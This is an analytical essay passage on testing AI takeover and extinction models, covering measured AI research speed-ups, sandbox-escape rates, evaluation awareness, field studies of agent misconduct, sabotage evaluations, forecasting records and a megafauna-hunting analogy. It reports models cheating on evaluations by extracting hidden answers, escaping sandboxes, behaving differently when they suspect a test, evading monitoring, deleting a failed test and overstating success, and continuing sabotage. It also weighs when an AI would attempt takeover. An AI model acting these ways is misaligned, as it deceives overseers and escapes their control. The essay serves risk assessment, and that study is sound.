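Sienicki and Sienicki define a "capability–control gap" as the difference between what AI systems can do and people's capacity to monitor, limit and stop them. They point out that neither quantity has an agreed measure, so nobody can calculate the gap yet. Even with a common scale, modellers could not tell from the gap's trend alone whether it was dangerously wide. They can make more progress with narrower quantities.

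One of these is how much AI speeds up AI research. In November, METR estimated that AI was making research at Anthropic about 1.9 times as fast, and possibly up to three times as fast (reported in Mowshowitz, *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its model Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, had found no sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. The two findings are compatible, but METR's range is too wide to show whether AI has doubled the pace of research.

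Repeated measurements would test a growth model better than a single measurement. Kokotajlo's rule of thumb is that the excess over programmers' normal speed doubles every five months, so a twofold speed-up would become threefold after five months and fivefold after ten. If careful measurements stayed near twofold for a year, that would be strong evidence against the rule. METR's figure of 1.9 can't serve as the starting point because it covers research as a whole, not just programming.

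Tests of capability have their own problems, including cheating by the models. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same setup. On one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The measurement depended heavily on how METR detected and treated attempts to cheat. AI companies can also influence what outside testers publish. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary in which METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research.

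A takeover model also depends on whether an AI will break rules that stand in its way. Testers can put the AI in a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from other systems, and see whether it gets out. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found fewer escapes by Mythos 5.2 in controlled tests.

An escape rate measured on one model may therefore be wrong for its successor. Even a low rate can make an escape likely if a model gets many opportunities. If a model escaped in 3% of tests, and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one escape in 100 tests would be about 95%. But if the testers had weakened the sandbox on purpose, the 3% would apply only to opportunities that a well-built sandbox seldom offers.

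### When a model suspects a test

AI models often recognise that they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, mentions models' increasing awareness of tests when discussing the limits of its methods.

Let *a* be the share of test runs in which a model suspects a test, *x* its rate of rule-breaking in those runs, and *y* its rate when it suspects nothing. Then

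measured rate = *ax* + (1 − *a*)*y*.

A modeller interested in how an AI model behaves when it does not suspect a test needs *y*. Suppose the AI model suspects a test in 96% of runs, and testers measure rule-breaking in 3% of all runs. Then *y* could be anywhere from zero, if every violation occurred in runs where the model suspected a test, to 75%, if every violation occurred in the other 4%. Running the same test more times would not narrow that range unless the testers also recorded which runs the model suspected were tests.

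Testers can estimate the difference between *x* and *y* by telling a model that it is being tested. In a quick experiment described in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. In some runs, an added line told the models that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without that line and 7% with it, while the older Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). If a model cheated 7% of the time when it suspected a test and 34% when it didn't, and it suspected a test 96% of the time, testers would measure about 8% and might never learn about the 34%.

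The result is tentative, as peralice stresses, and comes from a single trap. The experiment also nearly went wrong because Fable 5.2 misdescribed its own solutions, which made some runs that the automated grader had marked as cheating look at first like the grader's mistakes.

Models that suspect they are being tested don't always look safer. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests with comparable decisions in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the evaluation's purpose changed its success rate substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. That would fit the Fable experiment, in which the added line told the model what the benchmark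 measured.

To correct a measured rate, a modeller therefore needs to know both the direction and the size of the effect. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic provides little or no estimate of either for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic does report how often awareness of a test seems to shape the model's behaviour. Investigators examined the model's internal activity during safety audits and linked that awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But these percentages don't show the direction of the effect, because a model that suspects a test could act more cautiously, act less cautiously, or guess wrongly what the testers want.

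### Precursors and what they can prove

Records of ordinary use avoid much of this difficulty. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions in which AI agents wrote software. Agents severely evaded monitoring in about 2% of the sessions and severely oversold their success in about 2%. In one session, an agent deleted a test it had failed to update and then reported that it had converted all the tests.

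Whether such behaviour is a precursor depends on the takeover model being tested. An agent that exaggerates its success may simply be trying to finish the job, whereas takeover models usually require an AI with aims beyond the current task. Anthropic monitored the use of Mythos 5.1 and found no long-term strategic deception. The serious rule-breaking it reported was aimed at completing the user's task. However, an outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 exploit a sandbox vulnerability to read files outside its environment, which Anthropic rated as low severity.

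Sabotage of safety research would be closer to what the takeover models describe. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) looks for it in simulations where an AI model works as a research assistant inside a leading AI laboratory. In tests of newer models, the AI Security Institute found none that started sabotage unprompted. When the institute placed models partway through work in which sabotage had already begun, Mythos Preview actively continued it 7% of the time, Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time, and Opus 4.7 never did.

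How much such a finding should change someone's confidence in a model depends on what each model predicted beforehand. Suppose a takeover model gives a 60% chance that testers find unprompted sabotage by 2030, and a rival model gives 20%. If testers find some, the odds on the takeover model triple. If they find none, the odds halve. Someone who had given the takeover model a 20% chance would now give it 43% or 11%, and someone who had given it 0.1% would now give it about 0.3% or 0.05%. The modeller has to commit to the 60% in advance, because afterwards it is easy to claim that the model predicted whatever the testers found.

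A model in which the AI hides its intentions until it can win is much harder to test this way. Both this model and one in which the AI is harmless predict that tests will show no warning signs, so a test that shows none can't distinguish them. To make the hiding model testable, someone would have to specify where the concealment should fail, perhaps in the AI's internal activity or in weaker systems that are bad at hiding.

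People also respond to precursors, which changes what happens next. In August, the AI Security Institute reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had gone beyond their task and taken sustained action against real people after testers gave them internet access. According to the institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it responded by pausing its riskiest hacking tests, tightening internet access and monitoring tests as they ran. By October it could resume most of the work. A model that predicts worsening incidents has to include such reactions, or a quiet month after a pause would wrongly count against it.

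### Hunters and large mammals

Extinctions of other species are the closest comparison to human extinction, and at least one mechanistic model reproduces many of them at once. In 2001 the palaeontologist John Alroy simulated hunters spreading through North America near the end of the last ice age, among 41 species of large plant-eating mammals. He assumed that the human population grew slowly and that people hunted at random and with only limited effort. He took most of his other inputs from published values. The hunters could live on plants and small game, so they didn't starve when large animals became scarce.

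The simulation correctly predicted the fate of 32 of the 41 species, or 78%. It also came close to the observed values for human population density, the amount of game people ate, and how long humans coexisted with the species that died out. But more than half of the large mammals in the Americas died out, so predicting that every species would go extinct would probably have been right for more than half of the 41. The simulation did better than that, but by less than the 78% alone suggests.

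Modest hunting can be enough to wipe out a species that reproduces slowly. Suppose a species has a million animals and would grow by 5% a year without hunters. It survives if people kill 4% a year, but if they kill 6%, it shrinks by 1% a year and reaches its last animal after nearly 1,400 years. A species that can grow by 20% a year survives at either rate of hunting. UC Santa Barbara, where Alroy did the work, quoted him as saying that the extinctions took about a thousand years and that people didn't realise what was happening until it was too late.

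Before people arrived in North America, an observer could have counted the animals and their births, but could not have known the newcomers' population growth rate or hunting habits. The sceptic in the ground sloth reply to Cowen was asking for those numbers. Three types of ground sloth were among the animals that disappeared. People modelling AI are in a similar position to the observer. They can measure how much food people need and where the most isolated communities live, but they don't have the equivalent of the hunting rate.

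Alroy's task was also easier than forecasting, because he already knew which species had died out when he built the model. One of its rules kept animals within ranges estimated from fossils but let people go anywhere, which left the animals fewer places to escape to. But Alroy reports that his results held when he varied the inputs that the evidence left uncertain, which few models of AI extinction can match.

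Scientific American's *Humans Drove Mammoths and Other Megafauna to Extinction* reports his conclusion that extinction was unavoidable once people arrived. The simulation doesn't support so strong a claim, because it shows that hunting could have been enough without any change in climate but doesn't rule out that climate played a part.

### Forecasters with a track record

When nobody can measure a model's input, it usually comes from someone's judgement. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with a proven record on short-term questions. Over several months, participants made forecasts, debated them and revised them. In the results released with the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the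 median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall, and that both were clearly more accurate than educated members of the public. Both groups had underestimated progress in AI.

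Superforecasters underestimated AI progress more than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares the two groups' forecasts on three tests of language models, covering competition mathematics, academic knowledge and reading comprehension. Experts had given the scores that AI reached probabilities of 21% to 44%, while superforecasters had given them 7% to 20%. AI systems also reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which experts had given a probability of 8.6% and superforecasters 2.3%.

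On the Olympiad question alone, the result favours the experts by a factor of 3.7, the ratio of the two probabilities. Multiplying the superforecasters' 0.38% estimate of extinction by the same factor would be a mistake, because they could accept that AI improves faster than they expected and still believe that people will keep control of it, or that some people would survive losing control. The four results also share a cause, faster progress in language models, so they aren't four independent pieces of evidence. The record gives good reason to distrust the superforecasters' forecasts of AI capability, but much less reason to prefer either group's estimate of extinction.

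In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed even more. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 0.12%. They searched for questions that would resolve by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point. Either the important evidence will arrive later, or much of the disagreement is about things that no early observation would reveal.

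### Judging a proposed model

Anyone presented with a new model can put it through five checks:

1. Find the assumption that produces extinction, by changing the assumptions one at a time until people survive.
2. Vary that assumption over all the values the evidence allows.
3. Look for a rival model with equal support in which people survive.
4. Ask what observation would count against the model, and how probable the model makes it.
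5. Ask whether the decision at hand changes within the error range.

Saklakov's theorem describes when a selfish AI prefers takeover to cooperation, but it has a problem at the first check because it doesn't include any deaths. To model extinction, a modeller has to add a reason for the AI to kill people and a way for it to reach them all. The takeover result depends on combining a patient AI with a risk of shutdown that stays the same however people treat the AI. Lowering the discount factor, which measures the AI's patience, from 0.99 to 0.9 removes the motive for takeover, and no evidence yet rules out either value for a future system. A rival version, in which people who trust the AI leave it switched on, has just as much support and allows peace.

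An experiment could offer trained models a choice between a reward now and protection for later rewards. If they consistently ignored the later rewards without suspecting a test, the premise of a patient AI would look much weaker for systems trained in the same way. Whether a safeguard deters an AI also depends on how patient the AI is. Suppose a safeguard cuts an AI's chance of a successful takeover from 60% to 20%, and a failed attempt leaves it with nothing. With a 1% shutdown risk and a discount factor of 0.99, the AI needs at least a 51% chance of success before it will try, so the safeguard deters it. With a discount factor of 0.999, it needs only 9% and tries anyway. The safeguard still makes that attempt less likely to succeed, but people couldn't rely on it alone.

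Carlsmith's tree multiplies the probabilities of six premises to get about 5%. Halving any one of them halves the total, so no single assumption produces the result. But some of the probabilities could change more than others. Rapid progress might justify raising the first, that people can build such systems by 2070, from 65% to 95%, but the total would rise only to 7.5%. Varying the third, that safe systems are much harder to build, from 10% to 80% raises the total from 1.3% to 10%. Evidence about capability is the easiest to collect, but it therefore affects the total less than evidence about alignment does.

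The tree already gives survival a high probability, so a rival model matters only if its probability is very different. Freitas-Groff's comparisons with similar events meet that condition, with average probabilities of extinction as low as 0.03%. Observations could also count against the tree. If AI systems became far more capable and were widely used for years without a serious incident of power-seeking, the probability of the fourth premise, which predicts over a trillion dollars of damage, would have to fall.

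The last check uses the 0.1% to 36% range for extinction that the previous section derived from Carlsmith's premises. Counting only people now alive, a precaution that removed a tenth of the risk would save an expected 830,000 lives at the low end and about 300 million at the high end. If it cost $100 billion, that would be at most about $120,000 per life, far below the $10 million or more that American regulators typically consider worth spending to prevent one death, so the precaution would be worthwhile anywhere in the range. If it cost $20 trillion, as a long worldwide halt to AI development might, the cost per life would be about $24 million at the low end and $67,000 at the high end, and the decision would depend on which end is closer to the truth.
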